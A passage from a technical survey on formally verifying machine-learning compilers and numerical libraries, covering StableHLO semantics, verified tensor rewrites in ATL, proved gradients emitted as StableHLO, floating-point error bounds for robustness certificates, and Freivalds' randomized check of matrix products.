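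The size of the graphs is another obstacle. In a sample of about 200,000 graphs from Google's TPUs, Cano and colleagues found that more than 40% had over 10,000 instructions, even with each fused operation counted as one. A checker would have to work piece by piece. They have published a tool that cuts a graph into its fused operations, runs each on a TPU and compares the result with that of an unfused version or a slower reference program. This is testing rather than proof, but a validator could divide the graph in the same way.

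Yang and colleagues address rounding with a checker that decides whether two compiled GPU kernels in PTX always return the same bits. According to them, a positive answer is always right. On matrix multiplications and fused operations from PyTorch's compiler, the checker grouped equivalent versions correctly. On other reductions, it failed to match some equivalent versions and produced up to 2.5 times as many groups as necessary. Because it compares compiled versions with each other and not with the source, it would miss a mistake that both contain. It could, however, extend a proof about a slow version to a faster one.

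At the end of the pipeline, the compiler turns an operation into commands for the hardware. In *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) proved such a step correct for a linear layer on FlexASR, an open-source accelerator. A linear layer is a matrix product with a bias, as in the example above without the ReLU. The proof had to relate 29 loops, nested up to seven deep. A person lines up the loops of the two programs and describes how the hardware arranges its data, and a solver then completes the proof for fixed sizes. The method needs a formal model of the hardware, which FlexASR has. For XLA, somebody would first have to provide one for TPUs.

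### The missing definition of StableHLO

Verifying XLA means proving that the compiled program does what the StableHLO program specifies. Stating this in a proof assistant requires a machine-readable semantics for StableHLO that defines the result of every operation for every valid input. Translation validation also requires one, because the checker has to turn the source program into formulas.

The *StableHLO Specification* from OpenXLA, the project that develops XLA and StableHLO, describes the structure of programs, the individual operations and how they execute together. OpenXLA also provides an interpreter that runs StableHLO code as the specification describes. It supports 91 of the 96 operations specified so far. The exceptions are the Fourier transform, two random-number generators and two conversions for quantised numbers. The interpreter is useful for tests, but it computes the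 result for only one input at a time. To use it in a proof about all inputs, somebody would have to translate it into the language of a proof assistant.

Such a translation must specify every detail. Cano and colleagues give the example of a sum with an initial value other than zero. XLA's format checks accept the program, but its meaning is undefined, and the compiled code may give a different result from the reference program. Adding 2 and 3 to an initial value of 1 gives 6, but if the compiler splits the sum into two parts and starts each from 1, the total is 7. Neither result indicates a compiler bug, because the program breaks the rule that a sum must start from zero, which the checks don't enforce. A formal semantics would have to include that rule as a precondition.

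As of late 2026, there seems to be no published semantics of StableHLO in a proof assistant. The nearest substitute is TensorRight's definition of a sizeable part of HLO, but it is written for a solver and leaves out reshape. Its developers believe it is the first such definition for a production tensor compiler. George and colleagues define the meaning of TorchLean's graphs in Lean, but using that work to verify XLA would require a proved translation from those graphs to StableHLO. *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* (2026) contains Lean proofs about einsum, a general notation for matrix products and similar sums. The proofs hold for every semiring, meaning any number system whose addition and multiplication obey the usual laws. This includes the integers and the reals but not floating-point numbers, whose addition isn't associative.

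A StableHLO semantics would have to specify how to treat rounding. A relation that allows any accumulation order, like Appel's `sum_any`, would let the compiler reorder additions to optimise the code and still support an error bound.

### A compiler that keeps changing

StableHLO is fairly stable. OpenXLA guarantees that newer versions will accept a program for five years and older ones for two, so a semantics written now should not go out of date quickly. But the compiler underneath changes all the time. Each of the 142 fixes by Cano and colleagues altered it, and new chips and models require more changes. They conclude that correctness in such a compiler is "an ongoing operational discipline".

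A finished proof about XLA would hold for one version of its code. Users could stay on that version, but they would miss later fixes to everything the proof doesn't cover. To keep the guarantee on newer versions, someone would have to repair the proof after each change. For the simplifier's rules this could take little work, because TensorRight rechecks most of them in under a second and could run alongside the ordinary tests. A person would still have to notice that the C++ code had changed and update the version of the rule written for TensorRight. Proofs as long as the one by Koska and colleagues for a matrix product on Hopper GPUs would be much harder to maintain.

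A program can fall outside the proof even when the verified code hasn't changed. XLA chooses tile sizes using a model that predicts their performance, and Cano and colleagues point out that a change to this model may make a currently unused setting the default. They had found the bug that damaged the customer's metrics a few days before the damage occurred, while testing non-default settings, but had not yet released the fix. A proof that covered only the default settings would not have ruled out this bug.

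With translation validation, a compiler update doesn't invalidate earlier proofs, because each proof covers one exact compiled program. If the program is recompiled, the checker has to be run again. On NVIDIA GPUs, however, a program may ship only as PTX, which the driver translates into machine code when the program loads. Yang and colleagues warn that a driver update can then change the result's bits even if the program and XLA stay the same.

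## Can equivalent code be generated from a specification instead?

Instead of verifying cuBLAS or XLA, one can start from the mathematical definition and turn it into fast code in small steps, with a proof for each step. The generated code replaces the library, so nobody has to work out why the existing code is correct, which is especially hard for cuBLAS because NVIDIA doesn't publish its source. This approach has worked for cryptographic arithmetic in web browsers and, on a smaller scale, for tensor programs on CPUs. Nobody seems to have done it yet for matrix multiplication on a GPU at the speed of a vendor's library.

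### Choosing the loop invariant first

When Appel verified his sparse-matrix conversion, much of the work was finding a loop invariant for a program he had already written. Robert van de Geijn and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin developed a method called FLAME (Formal Linear Algebra Methods Environment), in which a person chooses the invariant first and derives the loop from it.

For C = AB, cut A into a left part and a right part, and cut B into a top part and a bottom part at the same place. Then

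$$AB = A_L B_T + A_R B_B$$

Partway through the computation, only part of this is finished. One natural invariant is C = A_L B_T. It holds at the start if A_L is empty and C is zero, and it gives the right answer at the end, when A_L is all of A. Each iteration moves the next few columns of A, called A₁, from the right part to the left, along with the matching rows B₁ of B. For the invariant to still hold, C must equal A_L B_T + A₁B₁, so the loop body has to be C := C + A₁B₁.

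Other invariants give other algorithms. If we split A and C into upper and lower rows, we can choose the invariant "the upper rows of C are finished", and the loop then computes a few complete rows at a time. Splitting B and C by columns gives a third version. A fast GEMM nests loops of all three kinds to use the cache well. For Cholesky factorisation, the method also produces three algorithms, which differ in speed.

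The choice of invariant can affect rounding. The first invariant changes the order of addition within an entry if the program computes A₁B₁ separately before adding it to C. Finishing whole rows leaves that order unchanged. Members of the FLAME group later extended the method to derive an error bound along with the algorithm.

FLAME falls short of a formal guarantee in two ways. Its derivations are systematic and can be partly automated, but no proof checker confirms them. Its algorithms also normally call an existing BLAS library for the small block products, so they replace the code built on GEMM but not GEMM itself.

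### From a triple sum to a tiled loop

In *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-Level Scheduling Rewrites*, Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) carry out this kind of derivation in Rocq. They write programs in ATL, a small language of tensor expressions, and prove every rewrite rule as a theorem about the language. A user then optimises a program by naming the rules to apply, and Rocq builds a proof that the final program is equivalent to the original.

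The matrix product makes a good example, and Liu (2026), in *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization*, works through it. Let gen stand for building a list, so that gen over i < N of e is the list whose i-th entry is e. For an N × K matrix A and a K × M matrix B, the definition is

$$C=\operatorname*{gen}_{i<N}\ \operatorname*{gen}_{j<M}\ \sum_{k<K}A_{ik}B_{kj}$$

The compiler turns each gen and each sum into a loop:

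```c
for (i = 0; i < N; i++)
  for (j = 0; j < M; j++)
    for (k = 0; k < K; k++)
      C[i*M + j] += A[i*K + k] * B[k*M + j];
```

This code is slow because the inner loop jumps through B from row to row. One law of ATL fixes that:

$$\operatorname*{gen}_{j<M}\ \sum_{k<K}e\;=\;\sum_{k<K}\ \operatorname*{gen}_{j<M}\ e$$

A list of sums equals a sum of lists. Applying this identity swaps the loops over j and k, so the inner loop reads B along a row, whose numbers are adjacent in memory. Each entry of C still receives its products in the order k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the rounded result doesn't change.

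Tiling takes more care. The program should compute C in small squares of T × T entries, so that it reuses numbers while they are still in the cache. The law behind it cuts a list of length n into pieces of length T, fills up the last piece with zeros, joins the pieces again and removes the padding:

$$v=\mathrm{truncate}_n\big(\mathrm{flatten}(\mathrm{split}_T\,v)\big)$$

For example, if n = 10 and T = 4, there are three pieces, and the last is padded with two zeros. Truncation then brings the length from 12 back to 10.

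It isn't enough to split the loops, because the compiler would normally store the entries in the order in which it computes them. Take a 4 × 4 matrix and 2 × 2 tiles. The entry in row 0 and column 2 is the fifth one computed, so the compiler would store it in fifth place, which belongs to row 1 and column 0. Liu and colleagues solve this by leaving operations such as flatten and transpose in the program. In ATL these are ordinary functions, so the usual laws apply to them. The compiler generates no separate loop for them, but uses them to work out where each entry belongs. Applied to the rows and columns of the original definition, the law gives

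```c
for (io = 0; io < (N+T-1)/T; io++)
  for (jo = 0; jo < (M+T-1)/T; jo++)
    for (ii = 0; ii < T; ii++)
      for (ji = 0; ji < T; ji++)
        if (io*T + ii < N && jo*T + ji < M)
          for (k = 0; k < K; k++)
            C[(io*T + ii)*M + jo*T + ji] +=
              A[(io*T + ii)*K + k] * B[k*M + jo*T + ji];
```

The test in the middle skips the padding. It can fail only in the last tiles, so applying another law, that a list equals its first part followed by the rest, separates those tiles from the others. The main loops then run without the test.

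A fast library would also divide the sum over k. The law for that is

$$\sum_{k<K}e(k)=\sum_{k_o<\lceil K/T\rceil}\ \sum_{k_i<T}\,[k_oT+k_i<K]\;e(k_oT+k_i)$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 8,648 terms and steps of 64, the outer sum has 136 steps, and the bracket removes 56 surplus terms from the last one. The faulty cuBLAS routine took only 135 steps and lost the final 8 terms. The corresponding law, with K/T rounded down, is false, so nobody could have proved it and a derivation could not have used it.

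This step can change the rounding, depending on where the program keeps the subtotals. ATL's compiler turns a sum inside a sum into two loops that add to the same entry of C, so the order of the additions stays the same. A library that adds up each block separately groups the terms differently.

| Step | Law | Changes the rounded result? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the loops over j and k | A list of sums equals a sum of lists | No |
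| Tile the rows and columns | Split, join and remove the padding | No |
| Separate the edge tiles | A list equals its first part followed by the rest | No |
| Give each block of k its own subtotal | Addition is associative | Yes |
| Keep several running sums for vector instructions | Addition is associative and commutative | Yes |

Liu's versions of the matrix product need only the first three steps, which don't change the order of addition. They still have no guarantee about rounding, because the theorems are about real numbers. When Liu and colleagues measured speed, they also compiled the C code with clang's fast-math option, which lets clang reorder additions and assume that no infinity or NaN occurs. The resulting bits can therefore differ from those the C program would produce as written.

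The same laws can replace a library or rearrange a computation so that a library can run it. Convolution, for example, is often computed as a matrix product by first copying overlapping pieces of the image into a large matrix, a technique called im2col. Programmers usually explain im2col with diagrams, but Liu and colleagues derive it in six rewrites. These name the repeated reads from the image and move them out of the loops, leaving a standard matrix product. Halide, an image-processing language used in Adobe Photoshop and YouTube, can't express this transformation.

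### A proof for the compiler

In 2022 the step from ATL to C was still unverified. Liu, Bernstein and colleagues verified it in *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (2024), and in doing so found that the compiler was unsound for some programs.

Suppose a program builds a list of five entries and removes the first two. The compiler implemented the removal by shifting the storage position, which gives

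```c
for (i = 0; i < 5; i++)
  o[i - 2] = e(i);
```

The first two passes write to memory in front of the array. Programs derived with the proved rules never do this, because the rules remove only padding, which the program never writes. But the language didn't enforce this, so the compiler's correctness theorem was false as first stated.

Liu and colleagues added a type system that works out which positions of each tensor hold padding, and accepts a truncation only if it removes nothing else. It accepts the tiled matrix product, although the padding there arises from a condition on four loop variables. They proved in Rocq that if an ATL program passes this check and evaluates to a tensor t, then running the compiled program on a zeroed output array leaves the entries of t in their proper places. The proof needs many conditions on intermediate storage positions, but these don't appear in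 the final theorem, so readers don't have to check that they are sensible.

This proof targets a small C-like language of loops, assignments and memory allocation, which uses exact real numbers instead of floating-point numbers. Someone who runs the code must therefore trust that this language matches C, that the C compiler is correct, and that rounding does no harm. Liu calls reasoning about actual machine arithmetic a valuable direction for future work.

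In her thesis, Liu also proves properties of CuTe layouts, the notation NVIDIA's CUTLASS library uses to describe where each tensor entry sits in memory and which thread handles it. A verified generator of GPU code would need such theorems, but ATL generates code only for CPUs. *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) extends ATL to sparse tensors, so that a user can derive a routine for the CSR format from the dense definition.

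The measured speeds are good, though none of them is for a dense matrix product:

| Generated program | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image blur in two stages | Halide | 3.71 ms against 3.75 ms |
| Image blur in tiles | Halide | 1.24 ms against 1.13 ms |
| Sparse matrix times vector, COO format | TACO, an unverified compiler for sparse tensors | 0.78 times the speed |
| The same, in blocks (BCSR) | TACO | 1.6 times the speed |
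| The same, in CSR and three related formats | TACO | About equal |

The two exceptions among the sparse results are COO and BCSR. For COO, TACO adds up neighbouring entries of the same row before storing them, which ATL can't yet express. For BCSR, ATL's derivation fixes the block size in the program, and the C compiler optimises loops of constant length better. A proof doesn't slow a program down when it runs, but generated code can be slow if the generator lacks a rule for some optimisation.

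The compilers Halide and TACO are strong competitors, but a vendor's GEMM is harder to match. A tuned GEMM depends on an inner routine written for one particular processor, whereas Liu and colleagues left vector instructions to clang.

### Generated arithmetic in web browsers

Fiat Cryptography, an MIT project that also uses Rocq, shows that generated code with a correctness proof can replace handwritten code in major software. It generates code for arithmetic on large integers modulo a prime, which browsers need to set up secure connections. Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL, which Chrome and Android use, includes this code.

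A common prime is 2²⁵⁵ − 19. A program can store a number modulo this prime as five 51-bit pieces in five machine words:

$$a=a_0+2^{51}a_1+2^{102}a_2+2^{153}a_3+2^{204}a_4$$

Multiplying two such numbers gives 25 products. The product a₁b₄, for example, belongs at position 51 + 204 = 255. Because 2²⁵⁵ equals 19 modulo the prime, the program can add 19a₁b₄ at position 0 instead. Programmers used to work out such formulas by hand for every prime and every word size.

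Fiat Cryptography has a single general implementation of modular multiplication, proved correct for any suitable prime and for numbers split into any number of pieces. To generate fast code, the system fills in a particular prime and carries out every calculation that doesn't depend on the input, which removes the loops and leaves only additions and multiplications. Another step, also proved correct, bounds the size of each intermediate number and checks that it fits into a machine word. The resulting C code was about as fast as the best handwritten C, and the one general proof covers dozens of primes.

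Amazon's s2n-bignum implements the same kind of arithmetic in handwritten assembly, with a separate proof for each routine. This takes more work per routine than generating the code, but it lets engineers use any processor-specific optimization. Both approaches are in use, so experience in cryptography doesn't show which is better.

Fiat Cryptography suggests why numerical libraries lag behind. Like s2n-bignum, it deals with exact arithmetic and short code of fixed size. Its generated C code was also fast enough for BoringSSL's maintainers to adopt. A GEMM generator has none of these advantages, except that a user who needs only equivalence over the reals can treat addition as exact.

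### Back ends generated from a chip's description

New AI chips often lack a good compiler, and writing one by hand takes too long because the designs keep changing. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* presents ACT, which generates the last stage of a compiler from a description of what each chip instruction does.

ACT turns the description into rules for replacing tensor expressions with instructions, and combines these with XLA's rules for replacing one tensor expression with another. It applies all the rules by equality saturation, a technique that keeps every equivalent form of a program at once. It then selects a form that consists entirely of the chip's instructions, and a constraint solver assigns the chip's memory.

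ACT generated back ends for six designs, including Amazon's Trainium, Intel's AMX matrix unit and the first version of Google's TPU. The generated code performed at least as well as existing compilers and expert-written libraries, and up to 6.88 times better. On Trainium, ACT could generate code for 2.3 times as much as Amazon's compiler could. Compiling a program of 390 operations took about half a second.

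These are the best speeds of any generator discussed here, but the guarantee is the weakest. The developers call their back ends sound, and define two programs as equivalent if XLA's rules can turn one into the other. By that definition, a compiler that used a false rule would still be sound, even though the compiled program would return wrong numbers. TensorRight has proved only some of these rules, and a false one could do more harm in ACT than in XLA, because equality saturation combines rules in ways that XLA's simplifier might never combine them. Correct results also depend on the description of the chip and on XLA, which still divides the work into tiles and writes the loops around them.

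For a lot of older software, the only specification is a sequential program. *Tenspiler* (Qiu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) searches for tensor operations equivalent to such a program and translates them for six software frameworks and devices. On average, the core computations ran 105 times as fast as the sequential code, and whole programs ran 9.65 times as fast. Most of that speedup presumably comes from the frameworks and devices, whose own code stays in the trusted base.

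### From a proved gradient to StableHLO

A proof can also stop at StableHLO, because existing machine-learning compilers accept it as input. Brett Koonce takes this approach in a self-published book, *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* (2026). Certigrad and TorchLean call a library for one operation at a time, whereas Koonce's system writes out a complete training step as StableHLO. IREE, a compiler comparable to XLA, then translates the StableHLO into code for a CPU or GPU.

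The first part of the project is a set of Lean proofs about gradients, similar to TorchLean's. During backpropagation, each layer receives a vector dy of the loss's derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs and must return the derivatives with respect to its inputs. Koonce proves 48 theorems about these gradients, for layers from matrix products to attention and for whole networks. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms.

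A proof about a formula says nothing about the text that a program prints, which is where code generators go wrong. A generator could take a correct formula and print a multiplication along the wrong axis. Koonce therefore puts a datatype between the two. A backward computation is not a string but a tree, whose nodes correspond to StableHLO operations. Three kinds of node are enough for a simple layer, and each has a defined meaning:

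$$\begin{aligned}
⟦\text{cotangent}⟧(dy)&=dy\\
⟦\text{dotGeneral}\ A\ e⟧(dy)&=A\cdot⟦e⟧(dy)\\
⟦\text{selectPos}\ x\ e⟧(dy)_i&=⟦e⟧(dy)_i\ \text{ if } x_i>0,\ \text{ otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}$$

For the layer y = max(0, z), where z = xW + b, the tree is `dotGeneral W (selectPos z cotangent)`. If z is (3, −2) and the cotangent dy is (5, 7), the inner node, `selectPos`, keeps the 5 and replaces the 7 with 0, because ReLU set the second entry of z to 0. The outer node, `dotGeneral`, then multiplies W by (5, 0).

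For each operator, Koonce proves a "bridge theorem", which states that the meaning of the tree equals the proved derivative. For a matrix product, both sides are the same expression, so the proof is a single word, but the proof for convolution is harder. Another theorem shows that inserting one tree into another combines their meanings as the chain rule combines derivatives. The proof for a whole network therefore follows from the proofs for its layers, and a new architecture made of the same operators needs no new derivative proofs.

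Finally, a printer walks through the tree and writes one small piece of StableHLO for each node. For dotGeneral it writes StableHLO's matrix product, and for selectPos it writes a comparison with zero followed by a selection. The generated programs include complete training steps (forward pass, backward pass and weight update) for the image classifiers ViT-Tiny and ConvNeXt-T.

Koonce sorts the resulting claims into three groups:

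| Group | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proven | The meaning of the tree equals the proved derivative |
| By construction | The StableHLO text is the printout of exactly that tree |
| Trusted, supported by tests | The text means what the tree means; IREE translates the text correctly; binary32 approximates the real numbers |

The middle group is easy to overestimate because it guarantees where the text comes from but not what it means. If the printer swapped the two axes in every matrix product, the text would still be the printout of the right tree, but for a square W the program would run without an error and return the wrong gradient. Proving that this can't happen would require a formal semantics, which StableHLO still lacks. Koonce describes the guarantee as holding "up to one printer, IREE, and floating point".

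Koonce tested these assumptions more thoroughly than is usual. He ran the printed programs on a processor and an AMD GPU, and the results matched a separate NumPy calculation to about one part in a million. He also generated a JAX program from the same description of the network and compiled it with XLA. After the first training step on MNIST, the two programs' losses agreed to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a simple network but only to about 10⁻⁴ for a convolutional one, which he attributes to different orders of addition. A bug in either compiler would escape notice only if its effect were very small or these runs didn't trigger it. A mistake in the network's description would affect both programs equally, so comparing them would not reveal it.

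The theorems for ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest number in each small window) assume that no input to ReLU is exactly zero and that no window has a tie for the largest number, since the derivative doesn't exist in those cases. Koonce describes these cases as a set of measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen real input would almost never hit one. This is too optimistic for max-pooling if the network applies ReLU first, as many do. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so ties are common in the form of windows that contain only zeros. These ties are harmless because ReLU's backward step sets the derivatives for those windows to zero, but a proof that joins the two theorems doesn't cover them.

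The project moves the boundary between verified and trusted code one layer lower than TorchLean does. The derivative rules that Koonce proved also run on the GPU, whereas TorchLean relies on LibTorch's rules there. Everything below StableHLO remains unverified, including the loops, the order of addition and the GPU kernels, so the trusted base now includes a compiler in place of LibTorch's derivative rules. Koonce has so far added rounding theorems only for small networks.

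### Is generating code better than verifying it?

Generating code from a specification gives a smaller trusted base only in comparison with using an unverified library. A proof that OpenBLAS is correct would remove it from the trusted base too. Both approaches would still require trusting the specification, the proof checker, the definitions of the machine's instructions and the hardware.

The main advantage of generating code is that the proofs can be reused. The tiling law holds for every tile size and every tensor, so a user who wants tiles of 32 instead of 64 doesn't need a new proof. By contrast, Koska and colleagues needed a long new proof for every GPU kernel they verified. Generation also avoids the problem of closed source. The order of addition is known from the start, so error bounds and verifiers can use the actual order instead of one recovered by experiment.

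The argument against generating the code is that it may be slower than the vendor's. Verifying an existing library leaves its speed unchanged, whereas a generated library starts with no users and must compete with the vendor's code on every new chip. How much slowness people will accept depends on the work. Someone certifying a small classifier would hardly notice code running at half the vendor's speed. But if a training run spends 100 days on matrix products, code at 90% of the vendor's speed adds 11 days, and few companies would pay for that extra time to get a proof.

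Nobody has to trust whoever chooses the rewrites, because every sequence of proved rules produces a program that is correct over the reals. An automatic search could try thousands of sequences and keep the fastest program. A language model could also choose the rewrites, much as in the projects where models write GPU kernels together with proofs. This makes it easier to adapt a generator to a chip with a larger cache or more threads.

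A chip with new kinds of instructions is a bigger problem, because search can't supply their definitions. To use Hopper's asynchronous tensor cores, a generator needs proved rules for overlapping copies and multiplications, which made the Hopper proof by Koska and colleagues so long. With luck, most of that work would produce rules that later programs can reuse. The generator also needs a definition of what each instruction computes. To prove anything stronger than equivalence over the reals, its developers would have to start from the tensor-core models that outsiders have recovered by testing, and repeat that work for each generation of GPUs.

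## Can a guarantee be kept without verifying the library?

Many users need to know only that cuBLAS's errors are too small to matter to them, not that the library is correct. They can assume a limit on those errors and prove their guarantee with enough slack to absorb them. They can also check each matrix product after the library returns it. Neither approach needs the library's source code.

### Leaving room for rounding errors

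If each of a classifier's computed scores is wrong by at most δ, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2δ. The label therefore stays the same if the top score leads every other score by more than 2δ in exact arithmetic. A verifier must prove this margin for every input in the certified region, and the error bound δ must hold for all of those inputs.

TorchLean includes theorems for this last step. According to LeanDojo's *Float32 Soundness*, these theorems widen a bound proved over the real numbers by a margin so that it also holds for the binary32 result. They assume that all values are finite and that the running program rounds as the proof model does.

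The same condition is useful while a classifier is running. Kasa and colleagues used a slower reference setting to recompute only the predictions with small margins, which were 22% of the total, and caught all 44 label changes in a held-out test. This procedure would give a guarantee if δ were proved.

### Why the proved error explodes

Proving a δ small enough to be useful is hard. Koonce tried this in *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* for a small MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons each and ten outputs. His theorem assumes that every rounding has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴. It covers every order of addition, as it must, because the compiler IREE may reorder sums. It also assumes that no weight exceeds 0.6 in absolute value, and the largest weight in the network he trained was 0.52.

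The theorem limits the error in a score to 5,100. When Koonce compared a binary32 run with a binary64 run, the scores differed by only 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 300 million times smaller than that limit. The theorem guarantees a label only if its margin is above 10,200, far more than such a classifier is likely to reach.

A rough calculation, which is not Koonce's proof and ignores the biases, gives a bound of about the same size. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a neuron in the first hidden layer can reach at most 784 × 0.6 = 470.4. Each of the next two layers can multiply the largest value by 512 × 0.6 = 307.2. A score could therefore be as large as

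$$470.4\times 307.2\times 307.2\ \approx\ 4.4\times 10^{7}$$

Between a pixel and a score, a term goes through at most 784 + 512 + 512 = 1,808 roundings. Together they introduce a relative error of about 1,808 × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.011%. Multiplying the two figures gives an error of about 4,800.

Almost all of this number comes from the amplification rather than the roundings. The amplification assumes that every pixel is white and every weight is 0.6, whereas the weights in a trained network have both signs and most are much smaller. The bound also grows rapidly with depth. By the same arithmetic, one more layer of 512 neurons would raise it to nearly two million.

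Training has the same problem. For a last-layer weight after one training step, Koonce proved that the error is at most 1.25, about twice the largest weight he allows, but he measured an error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. His gradient theorems also require every ReLU input to be farther from zero than its accumulated rounding error, because a change of sign would switch the derivative between 0 and 1. None of the 29.5 million inputs he measured changed sign, but the rough calculation gives a worst-case error of about 11 at the second hidden layer, and few inputs there are likely to be that far from zero. He concludes that anything beyond toy networks needs bounds computed from the actual run.

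### Bounds for actual weights and inputs

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) computes such bounds for networks of dense layers with ReLU. It replaces the largest possible weight with each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's matrix can lengthen a vector. A 512 × 512 matrix filled with 0.6 has a spectral norm of 307.2, the same factor as in the rough calculation, but a matrix with mixed signs usually has a much smaller norm.

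The bound still grows from layer to layer. Let D_{ℓ−1} be the largest possible error in the vector entering layer ℓ, and r_{ℓ−1} the largest possible length of that vector in exact arithmetic. Then

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell(r_{\ell-1})$$

The factor α is slightly above the layer's spectral norm and amplifies the old error. The term β is the layer's own rounding error, which grows with r.

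To certify an image x, Murray also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the exact margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If m̂(x) is the computed margin, the label is the same for every input within distance ε of x, provided that

$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{centre}}-E_{\text{ball}}>0$$

holds for every competing class. Rounding appears twice in this condition because L applies only to the exact network. E_centre covers the difference between the computed and exact margins at x, and E_ball covers it at any other input in the region. A separate check rules out overflow.

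Running the network in binary64 as well makes both terms smaller. At x, the error of the binary32 run is at most the difference between the two runs plus the tiny proved error of the binary64 run. The other inputs in the region can't all be measured, but the binary64 run gives the actual lengths of the vectors inside the network at x. Adding the most these lengths can grow within distance ε gives a smaller r for the whole region.

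The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray certified for binary32 networks.

| Data set | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With binary64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (handwritten characters) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
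| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

So slack causes little loss on five of the six tasks. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 because its inputs have large norms compared with the distance ε, and rounding errors grow with the norm of the input. The network's size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture.

Each certificate takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, using LAProof, but the certifier is a separate, unverified Python program. The error formula holds for any order of addition, although the Rocq version fixes the order from left to right. When an attacker had chosen the weights to make rounding errors enormous, the certifier correctly certified nothing at the usual distances.

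The method fails in 16-bit arithmetic (binary16), where Murray could not certify any input. His error model assumes that sums are also kept in binary16, whereas GPU libraries usually keep them in binary32. Modeling that mixed arithmetic should give better bounds, but he leaves it to future work.

### Intervals and random errors

Interval arithmetic also uses the actual weights and inputs. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses each input's upper limit if the weight is positive and its lower limit if the weight is negative. According to George and colleagues, TorchLean can also evaluate its graphs with intervals, so the limits apply to the network the user defined.

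Szász and colleagues showed that rounding an interval's limits outwards isn't enough if the library adds in a different order. A verifier can fix this by widening each interval by the standard error bound for a sum, which covers every order. For the weights 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ with all inputs equal to 1, this widens the interval from [2, 2] to about [−6, 10]. The wider interval contains both libraries' results, 0 and 2, and extends to both sides of the threshold of 1, so the verifier correctly does not certify the label.

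Intervals quickly become too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1. The verifier DeepPoly reduces this problem by tracking linear relations between neurons. Murray compared it with his own method on five image classifiers, counting the correctly classified inputs that each method certified. When DeepPoly included binary32 rounding, it kept 99.6% of them on MNIST but only 1.3–70% on the other data sets. Murray's method kept 98% or more on four data sets and 77% on CIFAR-10.

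Probabilistic error analysis uses the fact that some rounding errors are positive and others negative. If they behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, many cancel, and the error of a sum of n terms typically grows with √n instead of n. For 1,024 terms, that is a factor of 32 instead of 1,024. Murray cites a 2026 paper by Beuzeville and colleagues that analyses rounding in neural networks both ways.

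But the inputs determine the rounding errors, so the assumption can be false. When a program adds ones in bfloat16 and the sum gets stuck at 256, every later rounding goes in the same direction. An attacker can also look for inputs that produce unusually large errors. For Koonce's network, replacing 1,808 by its square root would lower the rough bound only from 4,800 to about 110, because the amplification stays the same. Probabilistic analysis describes typical errors well, but it can't support a certificate that covers every input in a region.

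### Checking a product with a random vector

A program can instead check the matrix product the library returns. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to do this in 1977. To test whether C = AB, the checker picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes three matrix-vector products and no matrix-matrix product. For n × n matrices, *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives the number of operations as 3n(2n − 1). Ordinary multiplication takes n²(2n − 1), so the test needs 3/n as many, which is 0.07% for n = 4096.

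Suppose each entry of x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If C is wrong, the error matrix Δ = AB − C has some nonzero entry Δᵢⱼ. The test misses the error only if Δx is zero, so row i must give

$$\Delta_{ij}x_j+\sum_{k\ne j}\Delta_{ik}x_k=0$$

Whatever the other entries of x are, at most one of the two values of xⱼ satisfies this equation. A wrong product therefore passes the test with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes 20 independent rounds is below one in a million, and those rounds together take only 1.5% as many operations as the multiplication.

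The randomness matters. A method that Huang and Abraham published in 1984 compares the row and column sums of C with sums computed from A and B. Ji and colleagues give an example that it can't detect:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad C'=\begin{pmatrix}6&5\\6&7\end{pmatrix}$$

C′ is the correct product C with its columns swapped, and both matrices have the same row and column sums. Freivalds' test detects the swap if the random vector x is (1, 0) or (0, 1), which happens half the time. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) presents an equally fast method that needs no randomness, but it requires that at most one entry be wrong, and library bugs often affect many entries.

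The checker should choose x only after the library has returned C, because a malicious supplier who knew x could prepare a wrong product that passes. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a design that freezes the claimed product before drawing the vector x. An accidental bug can't depend on x, so any independent random choice of x is enough for ordinary libraries.

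The test takes longer than its operation count suggests, because GPUs spend most of a matrix-vector product fetching numbers from memory. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that a simple loop over the random vectors adds 3–12% to the running time, even for matrices with 16,384 or more rows. Testing all the vectors together as one thin matrix is several times faster. *Maverick* (2026) points out that the test saves nothing when the library multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because checking the product takes as much work as recomputing it.

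### What rounding does to the test

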